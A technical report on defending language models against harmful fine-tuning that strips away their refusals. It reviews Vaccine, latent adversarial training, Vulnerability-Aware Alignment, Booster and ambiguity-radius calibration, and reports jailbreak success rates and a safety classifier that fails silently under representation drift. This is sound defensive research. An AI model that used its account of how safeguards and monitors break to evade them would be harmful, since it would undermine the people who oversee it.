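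An experiment on Llama3-8B compared refusal training alone with a version that added adversarial training at both the input embeddings and the hidden layers. The success rate fell from 13.5% to 6.8% for attacks that write the start of the model's answer, and from 14.3% to 3.3% for attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt. The adversarial version took nine times as much computation, and the score on a broad test of knowledge dropped from 63.9% to 61.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hidden-layer shifts from that of the input shifts.

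Only one of their experiments changes the weights after the defence is applied. They removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a 7-billion-parameter model, then retrained it on the same two examples for up to 20 steps. This retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance when the knowledge was removed without LAT, and 59.9% when it was removed with LAT. This is direct evidence that training against hidden shifts can slow the recovery of removed knowledge during later fine-tuning, though retraining on two examples still undid more than half of the removal.

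## Giving more weight to the safety examples that are forgotten first

Fine-tuning can make a model answer one harmful request while it still refuses another, but Vaccine and latent adversarial training don't account for which safety examples need the most protection. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA), Chen, Han and colleagues group the safety examples by how easily fine-tuning makes the model forget them, then train more on whichever group the model is doing worse on. They believe this is the first use of DRO against harmful fine-tuning (the earlier Vaccine paper doesn't describe its method as DRO).

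### Finding the fragile examples

The provider has no customer data at the alignment stage, so Chen and colleagues simulate customer fine-tuning with a proxy dataset. The proxy is Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. They fine-tune an aligned model on this data and check at $T$ points during training whether it still answers each alignment prompt safely.

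Let $H_i^t$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$ is harmful and 0 if it is safe, with $t=0$ before the rehearsal starts. Each prompt gets a count,

$$F_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb 1\,[H_i^t>H_i^0].$$

An example belongs to the vulnerable group if $F_i>0$ and to the invulnerable group if $F_i=0$.

A prompt that fails at one checkpoint therefore counts the same as one that fails at all of them. The formula also misclassifies prompts that the model never learned to refuse. If the aligned model already gave a harmful answer before the rehearsal, $H_i^0=1$ and the count stays at zero, so the prompt is placed in the invulnerable group. A provider who copies the method should move such prompts to the vulnerable group. Chen and colleagues call their partition relatively simple and suggest a continuous scale of vulnerability as a next step.

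### Whether the same examples fail each time

Rehearsing fine-tuning on proxy data is useful only if the customer's data would make the model forget the same examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on film reviews mixed with 0%, 10% and 20% harmful data. They also held the harmful share at 10% and compared film reviews, school mathematics and news classification. The model forgot about twice as many examples with harmful data as without. In both comparisons, the forgotten sets overlapped substantially, measured as the number of examples forgotten in all three runs divided by the number forgotten in the run that forgot the fewest.

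Dividing by the size of the smallest set makes the overlap look large. Suppose a provider has 2,000 examples, clean fine-tuning overturns 200 of them, and each of two harmful runs overturns the same 200 plus 200 more. The ratio is 100%, even though the clean run found only half of what each harmful run broke. Random sets of these sizes would have a ratio of about 4%, so a high ratio does show far more overlap than chance would produce, but it doesn't show that one rehearsal finds most of the fragile examples.

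Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, studied the same question for ordinary text. They fine-tuned OLMo models (open models with public training data) on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents of the kind the models were first trained on. The simplest approximation of their results is $Z_{ij}\approx a_ib_j$, where $Z_{ij}$ is the rise on document $j$ after task $i$. If this were exact and every $a_i$ were positive, all tasks would rank the documents in the same order, and fine-tuning on any one task would reveal that order. The formula explained more than half of the variance.

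It may explain less in newer models. A sum of three such products explained more than 88% of the variance for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% for OLMo-7B and about 65% for its successor, OLMo2. What a more capable model forgets seems to depend more on what it is learning, which is a reason to rehearse with several different tasks. Comparing texts won't replace the rehearsals, because none of the similarity measures Jin and Ren tried had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1.

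### Group losses under a weight perturbation

The vulnerable examples are a minority of the alignment data, and their loss is more sensitive to changes in the weights. Chen and colleagues think the imbalance explains the fragility, because in average-loss training the gradients of the larger group dominate. VAA gives each group $i$ its own objective,

$$f_i(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i=\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\|},$$

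and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_i q_i f_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the group's average loss and the weights $q_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The perturbation $\epsilon_i$ is the single uphill step of sharpness-aware minimization, which VAA computes for each group separately. VAA therefore perturbs the model's weights, whereas Vaccine perturbs its hidden representations.

$\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns the safe answers before it has to keep them under perturbation. In practice, $\lambda$ is the probability of perturbing a given step. A plain step needs one backward pass and a perturbed step needs two. Excluding the rehearsal, the average is 1.5 passes per step, compared with 2 for Vaccine.

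The perturbation also helps with the memorisation problem that Sagawa and colleagues met on face photographs. Once every group's training loss is near zero, the group weights have nothing to act on, but perturbed losses can still differ. To first order,

$$f_i\approx\ell_i+\lambda\alpha\|\nabla\ell_i\| .$$

If two groups both have a loss of 0.02 but gradient norms of 0.5 and 3, then with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ their objectives are 0.07 and 0.32. Training now concentrates on the second group, which is more fragile.

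With an exact inner maximum, the objective at $\lambda=1$ would support a bound. Let

$$B=\max_i\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\alpha}\ \ell_i(\theta+\Delta).$$

If the customer's training moves the weights to some $\theta'$ within distance $\alpha$ of $\theta$, then for every mixture $q$ of the groups

$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta')\ \le\ \max_i\ell_i(\theta')\ \le\ B .$$

Real fine-tuning applies the same weight change to both groups, while VAA allows a different one for each group. This doesn't loosen the bound, because the two maxima can be taken in either order. But VAA approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step, so the value it computes is at most $B$ and may be well below it.

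### Updating the group weights

VAA starts with equal group weights. After each evaluation of the objectives, the basic rule is

$$q_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{q_i\,e^{\eta f_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta f_j}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Take two groups with weights of 0.5, objectives of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\eta=1$. The numerators are $0.5e^{0.8}\approx1.11$ and $0.5e^{0.2}\approx0.61$. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.65 and 0.35. If the objectives stayed the same, another update would give 0.77 and 0.23.

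The rule maximises $\eta\sum_i q_if_i$ minus the KL divergence from the old weights, so the weights move gradually towards the harder group. Sagawa and colleagues sometimes saw instability with an older algorithm that instead picked the worst group outright at every step. One line of the published derivation has a sign error that would favour the easier group, but the final rule is correct.

VAA's algorithm uses a noisier version of this update that takes less computation. It draws one group with probability $q_i$, trains on a batch from it, and updates only that group's weight, using $f_i/q_i$ in place of $f_i$. In the example, drawing the harder group turns 0.8 into 1.6 and raises that group's weight to 0.83, while drawing the easier group turns 0.2 into 0.4 and raises that group's weight to 0.60. On average, the logarithm of the harder group's weight divided by the easier group's still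 rises by 0.6, as in the full update.

Small weights make the noise much worse. If the easier group's weight had fallen to 0.05, a single draw would multiply it by $e^4\approx55$, bringing it to 0.74 after rescaling. In practice, the step size therefore has to be far below 1.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that their version of the algorithm converges when the loss is convex in the weights. After $T$ steps, the expected gap between the averaged model's worst-case loss and the best possible worst-case loss is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. A language model's loss is not convex, so the proof doesn't apply to it. They also construct a non-convex problem with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted sum of the two losses gives a model whose worst-case loss is 1.0. So even good final group weights don't guarantee a robust model.

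### Whether the optimum treats the groups equally

Chen and colleagues state that the optimal solution of their problem achieves an equal objective across all groups. Min-max problems don't have this property in general. Suppose no choice of weights brings the vulnerable group's objective below 0.3, and the model that reaches 0.3 has an objective of 0.1 on the other group. This model is optimal even though the two objectives differ. Raising the easier group's objective to 0.3 would make them equal without improving either.

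*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about error rates for groups of people. No group has a higher error rate under the min-max solution than under one that equalises the errors, and some may have a lower one. According to *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), equalising is guaranteed to avoid needless error only when the lowest achievable error is the same for every group.

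If one of two groups is strictly worse at the optimum, a small change in the model's weights can't alter which group is worse, so the model must already be at a local minimum of the worse group's objective. Equality between the groups therefore follows only if the model could still improve on the worse group at the other's expense.

Chen and colleagues also expect the group weights to become uniform at convergence. Even equal objectives wouldn't guarantee this, because the update then keeps the weights at their current values, whether or not those are uniform.

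Training can also be misled when the lowest achievable loss differs between data sources. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two sources. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both sources, and the loss is the squared error. An estimate's regret on a source is its loss minus the loss of the better estimate for that source.

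| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives an estimate of 0.6. This makes the error on the constant source much larger for a gain of 0.03 on the random one, where no estimate could have a loss below 0.25. Minimising the largest regret gives 0.3. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) also minimises the largest regret, because absolute losses are a useful way to compare groups only when the lowest achievable loss is the same for each group.

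Safety data could have this problem. Long, varied refusals are harder to predict word for word than a stock phrase, so a group that contains many of them has a higher minimum loss even if the model refuses just as firmly. VAA might keep training on that group after its loss has reached the minimum. A provider could train a separate model on each group to estimate the group's minimum loss, then subtract the estimate from the objective before updating the group weights. However, Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case in which DRO makes a more sensible choice than minimizing regret does, and a bound on the alignment loss still requires the losses without the minimums subtracted.

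### Small groups and repetition

Giving a small group extra weight means showing the model the same examples many times. Suppose 400 of 2,000 examples are vulnerable and the sampler draws from them 65% of the time. Over 10,000 draws, equivalent to five passes through the data, the model sees each vulnerable example about 16 times and each of the others about twice. It may memorise the vulnerable answers without becoming better at refusing similar requests.

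Diana and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst group's error on the training data and on new data depends mainly on the size $n$ of the smallest group, and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_i}$ to each group's loss, where $n_i$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tune. On photographs of birds, the correction raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. VAA has no such term, although a provider could easily add one.

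### Results on Llama and Qwen

Chen and colleagues aligned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 safe examples. They then fine-tuned it for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 examples, or 700 for general instructions, of which 10% were harmful. They trained all the weights in both stages. They compared VAA with Vaccine and two other methods, RepNoise and Booster. RepNoise pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise, and Booster trains the model so that it learns less from a simulated harmful update. The table gives harmful scores on 1,000 unseen prompts.

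| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32.87 | 27.89 | 27.69 | 25.90 | 20.00 |
| News topics | 33.07 | 27.29 | 30.28 | 31.87 | 21.12 |
| School mathematics | 41.63 | 41.83 | 34.66 | 41.04 | 31.08 |
| General instructions | 30.48 | 34.66 | 32.47 | 40.24 | 27.09 |
| Average | 34.51 | 32.92 | 31.28 | 34.76 | 24.82 |

VAA has the lowest score on every task. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models is about 4 points, so the 3.4-point improvement over ordinary alignment on general instructions could be chance. The improvements on the other three tasks are well outside that margin, but the margin doesn't include variation between training runs. Average fine-tuning accuracy was 56.77% with VAA and 56.23% with ordinary alignment. Both models scored below 9% on mathematics, so that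 result is weak evidence about usefulness.

VAA also helps when the customer's data are harmless. After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, the model aligned with VAA had a harmful score of 12.35, compared with 23.11 for ordinary alignment. When 20% of the data were harmful, the scores were 25.30 and 38.84. Most of that 13.5-point gap was therefore already there with clean data. Scores from before fine-tuning would show how much of the gap came from the VAA model starting out safer.

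The results by training length are less encouraging. With 10% harmful data, VAA scored 14.60 after one epoch and 20.00 after five, while ordinary alignment went from 27.69 to 32.87. Both rose by just over 5 points, so after the first epoch VAA lost safety no more slowly than ordinary alignment. VAA resisted the longer, harmful-only attacks in *A Few Steps Further* on one of four models.

Variants of VAA on film reviews help to separate its parts:

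| Variant | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Full VAA | 20.00 |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
| No grouping | 26.42 |
| Equal sampling from the two groups | 28.64 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 |

The variant without groups probably kept the weight perturbation. If so, perturbation and grouping each account for about half of the improvement over ordinary alignment's 32.87. A version with randomly assigned groups would test whether the rehearsal's labels matter or whether any adaptive sampling would work as well.

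Equal sampling scores 8.6 points worse than full VAA, which is puzzling because VAA's own sampler should ideally end up drawing equally from the two groups. Either the sampler's weights stay unequal, or how they change during training matters more than their final values. Sagawa and colleagues also found that adaptive weights worked better than equal sampling. The difference was largest on a language task, where worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with DRO and 64.8% with equal sampling.

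Training on the vulnerable group alone did much worse than full VAA, so the other examples are useful too. *Pharmacist* (2025) nevertheless selects a subset of the alignment data by a different criterion, and training on that subset was 2.46 times as fast as training on all the data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) selects safety examples to mix into the fine-tuning data and finds that clear refusals and a wide range of harm categories matter most. Only a provider who controls the fine-tuning can use this method.

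Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the groups they had found on Llama. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the harmful score was 22.11, compared with 33.07 for ordinary alignment and 29.48 for Vaccine. One rehearsal may be enough for several models, which would save a lot of computation. But VAA also beat ordinary alignment on Llama without any groups, so this result alone doesn't show that the groups from Llama helped Qwen.

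### Prompts outside the mixtures

VAA's ambiguity set contains every mixture of the two groups, combined with small changes to the model's weights. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes group DRO as interpolating between the sources in the training data. A request in a language absent from the alignment data belongs to neither group, so VAA's objective doesn't bound its loss.

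The bound can also fail when the mix of prompts within a group changes. Suppose 90% of the vulnerable group are prompts about fraud with a loss of 0.1, and 10% are prompts about weapons with a loss of 2. The group's average loss is 0.29. For a user who asks only about weapons, the average loss is 2, and no mixture of the two groups matches that user's prompts. Defining more groups, such as one for each combination of topic and vulnerability, would cover this case, but each group would be smaller and easier to memorise.

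The groups also come from a single rehearsal on an ordinarily aligned model. A customer who trains for longer or at a higher learning rate may cause the model to forget examples it retained in that rehearsal, and VAA's own training may change which examples are easily forgotten. Repeating the rehearsal on the finished model would reveal some of these changes.

The experiments test little of this, because the alignment prompts, the harmful fine-tuning data and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails or an enriched version of it. The examples differ, but the kinds of request are probably similar. A harder test would leave whole categories of harm out of both the alignment data and the rehearsal, and measure the harmful score on those categories after fine-tuning.

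## Setting the radius: protection against usefulness

If the radius is too small, real fine-tuning falls outside the ambiguity set and the bound doesn't apply. Too large a radius makes the model less useful, because it is trained to resist shifts that no customer's training will cause. Most of the precise formulas for the radius in DRO theory deal with limited data, which isn't the provider's main problem.

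### Sampling error and real change

The model that does best on a finite sample will usually do worse on the population behind the sample. Kuhn and colleagues call this the optimizer's curse, and a ball around the sample can correct for it. If the ball contains the population, the robust value is an upper bound on the population loss. They give a radius that achieves this with probability at least $1-\eta$. For the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, vectors with $m>2$ coordinates and a large enough sample of size $N$, it is

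$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/m},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on $N$, and extreme vectors must be rare. Halving this radius takes $2^m$ times as much data. That is about a thousand times as much for 10 coordinates, and an impossible amount for the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama2-7B hidden vector. The bound can also hold for a smaller ball that doesn't contain the population. Under further conditions, such as a smooth family of models, a radius of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/N}$ is enough. Halving that takes only four times as much data, and going from 10 coordinates to 4,096 raises it by a factor of just 1.9.

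Both radii shrink towards zero as data accumulate. The shift from downstream fine-tuning doesn't, because extra alignment prompts give the provider no information about how far a customer will move the hidden vectors. Suppose sampling error requires a radius of 0.06 with 2,000 prompts, and fine-tuning adds a shift of 0.9. If the sampling part halves when the data quadruple, collecting 8,000 prompts reduces the total only from 0.96 to 0.93. (In the combined guarantee derived earlier from held-out prompts, sampling error has its own term, so the radius there has to cover fine-tuning alone.)

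Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing guarantees need a radius that vanishes with more data, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting. They derive a bound for real change instead. Let $P_S$ be the distribution behind the training data, $P_T$ the one the model meets later, and $r$ the radius. Then

$$\text{excess loss under }P_T\;\le\;L\min_{P:\,W_1(P,P_S)\le r}W_1(P,P_T)\;+\;C(r)\;+\;C_n .$$

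Here $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss, $C(r)$ is a penalty for robustness that grows with $r$, and $C_n$ doesn't depend on $r$. If $P_S$ and $P_T$ are a distance $D$ apart, some mixture of the two lies in the ball and is $D-r$ away from $P_T$, so the first term equals $L\max(0,D-r)$. This term falls to zero as $r$ reaches $D$ and stays there while the penalty keeps growing, so a radius above $D$ can only make the bound worse.

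No formula supplies $D$. Without any information about the shift, reliable learning is generally impossible, so a provider has to estimate $D$ or assume it. Li, Mao and colleagues also study an alternative called robust satisficing, which replaces the radius with a target loss $\tau$. Training then looks for the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every }Q .$$

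They find that DRO is better when the size of the shift is known but not its direction. Satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. Satisficing might suit a provider who knows what alignment loss is tolerable but has little idea what customers will do.

### The cost of a set that is too large

The radius can decide which model DRO selects. In the report's first example, model A had losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on common and rare prompts, and model B had losses of 0.2 and 0.4. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows that for groups like these, with a small radius $\delta$ in the Pearson chi-squared divergence, the robust value is the average loss plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of the group losses. This is $0.18+0.24\sqrt\delta$ for A and $0.22+0.06\sqrt\delta$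 for B. The two are equal at $\delta\approx0.05$, which allows the rare type to grow from 10% of prompts to about 17%. If the rare type's share stays below that level, A is always the better model, but a larger radius selects B.

Protecting against hidden shifts can make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose the final hidden vector for "How do I kill a Python process?" is at a distance of 2 from the vector for a request to help kill someone. A model that refuses the second request under every final-layer shift of up to 2.5 must also refuse the first, because one of those shifts turns the harmful request's vector into the harmless one. To protect both the refusal and the helpful answer against shifts of up to $\rho$, the model has to keep the two vectors more than $2\rho$ apart. These mistaken refusals wouldn't show up in accuracy on film reviews.

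Hu and colleagues also found that some ambiguity sets are too flexible to be useful at any radius. They studied balls in which the adversary can reweight every example separately, such as a KL ball, and scored classifiers by their error rate. Every mistake then has a loss of 1 and every correct answer has a loss of 0, so the adversary can raise the error only by moving weight from correct answers to mistakes. At a given radius, the worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error. For example, at a KL radius of 0.154, ordinary error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% have worst cases of about 21%, 30% and 45%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error, provided the worst case is below 100%.

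Training normally uses a smooth loss in place of the error rate, so the result holds only under stronger conditions. If the model can be any function, the true distribution is known, and the loss is a standard one such as cross-entropy, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. The result is weaker for finite data and models that output a single score, including neural networks. In that case, any point where DRO training settles is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss that gives outliers more influence.

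These theorems cover only reweighting. A shift in hidden representations can turn a refusal into a compliant answer, so the ordinary refusal rate doesn't determine the worst case over a ball of such shifts. But restricting the adversary to changes that could plausibly happen is a relevant remedy for both reweighting and hidden shifts. Hu and colleagues let the adversary change the proportions of known groups but not the mix of examples within a group. The table gives their results for the worst case over group proportions, using linear models on census records and satellite images.

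| | Ordinary training | DRO, separate weight per example | DRO, one weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, ordinary error | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% |
| Census records, worst-case error | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Satellite images, ordinary error | 36.4% | 44.2% | 40.7% |
| Satellite images, worst-case error | 62.1% | 66.2% | 50.5% |

On the census records, group DRO, which lets the adversary reweight only whole groups, raised ordinary error by 3.4 points and lowered worst-case error by 11.3 points. Reweighting each example separately didn't help there and made results worse on the satellite images. For shifts in hidden representations, a similar restriction would limit the adversary to directions that fine-tuning produces.

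### Vaccine at six radii

Huang and colleagues trained models with Vaccine at radii from 0.01 to 10, then fine-tuned each model on film reviews with harmful data mixed in. The last column shows the loss on the alignment data at the first step of fine-tuning.

| Radius | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Initial alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4% | 0.0040 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0% | 0.0041 |
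| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6% | 0.0051 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8% | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0% | 0.0077 |

Between the smallest and largest radius, the harmful score falls by 10.2 points and accuracy by 5.4. Neither falls steadily, since both are highest at radius 0.1. The margin of error on differences in harmful scores is 6 points, so the overall fall is clearly real, but no single change from one radius to the next is. The loss of accuracy at radius 10 is also too large to be explained by chance, though the smaller losses at 2 and 5 could be due to chance.

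At face value, each point taken off the harmful score lowers accuracy more as the radius grows. Accuracy falls by 0.15 points for each point when the radius goes from 1 to 2, by 0.29 from 2 to 5, and by 1.9 from 5 to 10. This would favour a radius between 2 and 5 for film reviews, though sorting reviews into two classes is easy, and accuracy would probably fall more on harder tasks. None of the radii makes the model safe, as 44% of answers are still harmful at the largest.

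The initial alignment loss nearly doubles over the range, as expected when the model must fit its safe answers under larger perturbations. But fine-tuning then raises the loss by only 0.0012 at radius 10, compared with 0.0397 at radius 0.01. Vaccine evidently protects the loss it was trained on much better than it protects refusals to new prompts.

### Combining Vaccine with Booster

A provider can also protect the weights directly. Booster simulates a harmful update during alignment. With $g_h$ the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, it takes a trial step to $\tilde\theta=\theta-\epsilon\,g_h/\|g_h\|$, computes the gradient $\tilde g_h$ there, and returns to $\theta$. The actual update then uses

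$$g_s+\lambda\,(g_h-\tilde g_h),$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient on the safety data. The added term approximates the gradient of the amount by which the trial step lowers the harmful loss. Reducing that amount makes a customer's harmful training less productive.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines the two methods by computing $g_s$ under Vaccine-style hidden shifts, and calls the result VaccineBooster. Each Llama-2-7B model was aligned on 5,000 safe examples, then fine-tuned on 500 harmful ones. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's moderation tool and ranges from 0 to 1, with lower scores for safer text.

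| Method | Moderation score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 3 of 10 |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 5 of 10 |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 2 of 10 |

The combined method produced the safest text, while Booster alone preserved the most refusals. The paper suggests that hidden shifts mainly affect what the model writes and the weight term mainly affects whether it refuses, but it presents this as a pattern rather than an established effect.

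The evidence is very thin, since the comparison uses ten prompts and one run per method. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate from 24% to 76%, and two out of ten with a rate from 6% to 51% (95% Wilson intervals). If both models had a true refusal rate of 35%, each would have about a one-in-four chance of refusing five or more prompts, and about the same chance of refusing two or fewer. The model from a second VaccineBooster run with identical settings refused four prompts instead of two.

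The moderation score was 0.340 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.221 at $\rho=4$, which is consistent with the Vaccine results. But the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary task, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the larger radius reduced usefulness. It also didn't include a model with ordinary alignment for comparison.

### Why the same radius can mean different sizes

The two experiments both use $\rho=2$ as a standard setting, but the number means different things. Vaccine applies one limit to the shifts in all layers together. VaccineBooster scales the shift in each layer to length $\rho$, so with 32 layers the combined shift is

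$$\sqrt{32\,\rho^2}\approx5.7\,\rho .$$

At $\rho=2$ the total is about 11.3, more than the largest total that Huang and colleagues tried. VaccineBooster also divides the shift between layers differently. In the earlier two-layer example, with gradients of 0.03 and 0.04, Vaccine's shifts were 1.2 and 1.6. Under VaccineBooster's rule both would be 2, regardless of how much each layer affects the loss.

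A study of safety classifiers shows how easy it is to misjudge the size of a shift. Some systems detect toxic text with a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden vectors, and developers may keep using the same classifier after they update the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on 10,000 online comments, then added artificial drift to the vectors. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of the errors, so monitoring it wouldn't have revealed the failure.

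Sahoo and colleagues describe this noise as a rotation of about one degree, but 0.02 is the noise in each coordinate. Across 896 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about $0.02\sqrt{896}\approx0.6$. Adding it to a vector of length 1 turns that vector by about 31 degrees.

They report a similar collapse when they add one fixed vector of length 0.028 to every hidden vector. This result is hard to explain, because adding the same vector to each one would change every score by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact. They also caution that real updates may cause different drift. The study is good evidence that a classifier can fail without losing confidence, but weaker evidence that a one-degree shift is enough to cause that failure.

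### Choosing trial fine-tunings

A provider can estimate the radius by fine-tuning its own model on proxy datasets, which should include those most likely to damage safety. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues offer a way to find them in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026). For each fine-tuning task, they ranked about 7,800 safety examples by similarity to the task data, measured as the cosine between hidden vectors at the last token. They then aligned models on the most similar, the least similar or randomly chosen examples, and fine-tuned each model on the task.

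Models aligned on the most similar examples were usually less safe after fine-tuning. For Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, the harmful score after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries was 80.3 with the most similar set and 70.0 with the least similar. Some of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning, when the average scores were 16.7 and 10.3. On Llama-2-7B, most gaps were 5 points or less, and one was reversed. If the scores come from 300 prompts, as their rounding suggests, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

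Similarity within the fine-tuning data also mattered. Hsiung and colleagues sorted a general instruction dataset into 20 clusters and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of harmless requests for lists. The harmful score rose from 0 to 56.3, but only to 40.7 when the 100 examples were instead chosen for their resemblance to harmful data.

So a good set of proxies would include data similar to the alignment set, narrow and repetitive harmless data, ordinary mixed data, and datasets with different proportions of harmful data. Using similarity to choose proxies goes a little beyond the evidence, because the main experiment varied the alignment data for a given task and measured harmful scores, not shifts in hidden representations. A provider should use similarity to decide what to test first, then set the radius from the shifts it measures.

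### A calibration procedure

With the proxies chosen, the calibration could go as follows.

1. Align a model in the ordinary way and fine-tune a copy on each proxy, varying the learning rate, the number of steps and the type of adaptor.
2. On held-out harmful prompts, measure the per-layer shifts and combine them with the norm that the bound uses.
3. For each run, find the size that 95% of prompts stay below. Take the largest of these values as the first radius.
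4. Align a new model with that radius, converted to the training method's own units.
5. Repeat the fine-tunings on the new model and measure again. Raise the radius if the shifts exceed it, and try a smaller one if they are well below it.
6. When the model is final, measure the shifts once more in fresh runs, and test its usefulness.

Step 3 takes a quantile within each run because pooling all runs could hide a bad one. Suppose there are 20 runs of equal size, and every prompt in one of them exceeds the radius. That run makes up only 5% of the pooled measurements, so the pooled 95% quantile could still fall within the radius.

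Step 5 is necessary because robust training changes how the model responds to fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues found less accumulated drift in the Vaccine model than in the ordinary one, so a radius measured on the ordinary model may be too large. Suppose the ordinary model's shifts suggest a radius of 2, but a model trained at 2 has shifts of only 1.4. The provider might then try 1.5. If the model trained at 1.5 has shifts of 1.6, that radius is too small, and the provider could test something like 1.7.

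Step 6 uses fresh runs to avoid another form of the optimizer's curse, because a radius tends to look better than it is on the runs used to choose it. Suppose the provider makes 19 fresh runs and uses the largest of their 95% values as the radius for the bound. If the next customer's run comes from the same population, its 95% value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it exceeds the radius at most one time in 20. The 5% of prompts left outside the radius still count in the bound, adding a twentieth of the largest possible loss. The calculation gives no assurance against an attacker who picks extreme settings, because that attacker's run doesn't come from the same population.

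Other work on DRO has also used high quantiles. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) fits the radius to a high quantile of observed forecast errors and lets it vary with current conditions. It uses the pinball loss, which at the 95% level penalizes an error above the radius 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. A separate penalty keeps the radius from growing needlessly. A provider could likewise predict the shift from a customer's learning rate and number of steps, then evaluate the finished model's bound at the predicted radius.

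A less demanding method checks losses without measuring shifts. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects a radius by how often the robust value is at least as high as the average loss on held-out batches. It solves the problem again at every candidate radius because a larger radius doesn't necessarily cover more batches. For alignment, the provider would compare the robust value with the alignment loss after each proxy run. According to the paper, however, covering an average loss is different from containing the whole distribution. The robust value can exceed the average loss because most prompts barely moved, even though a few left the set and the model stopped refusing them.

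Training with the calibrated radius may reduce the model's usefulness too much. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can then lower the permitted learning rate or number of steps until the measured shifts fit within a smaller radius. A provider that releases the weights for download can't limit fine-tuning this way. A smaller radius chosen to preserve accuracy can still be a sensible training setting, but the bound at that radius won't cover the larger shifts already seen in the proxy runs.

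## Checking whether fine-tuning stays inside the ambiguity set

A radius taken from trial fine-tunings covers a new customer only if that customer's training moves the model no further than the trials did. To judge whether it will, a provider has to look at how training moves a model away from its aligned weights, and how quickly.

### Counting steps

Training moves the weights in $T$ steps, so the total movement is at most the number of steps times the longest step:

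$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|\;\le\;T\,s_{\max}.$$

This holds for any data and any optimiser. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning could even enforce it by capping both numbers.

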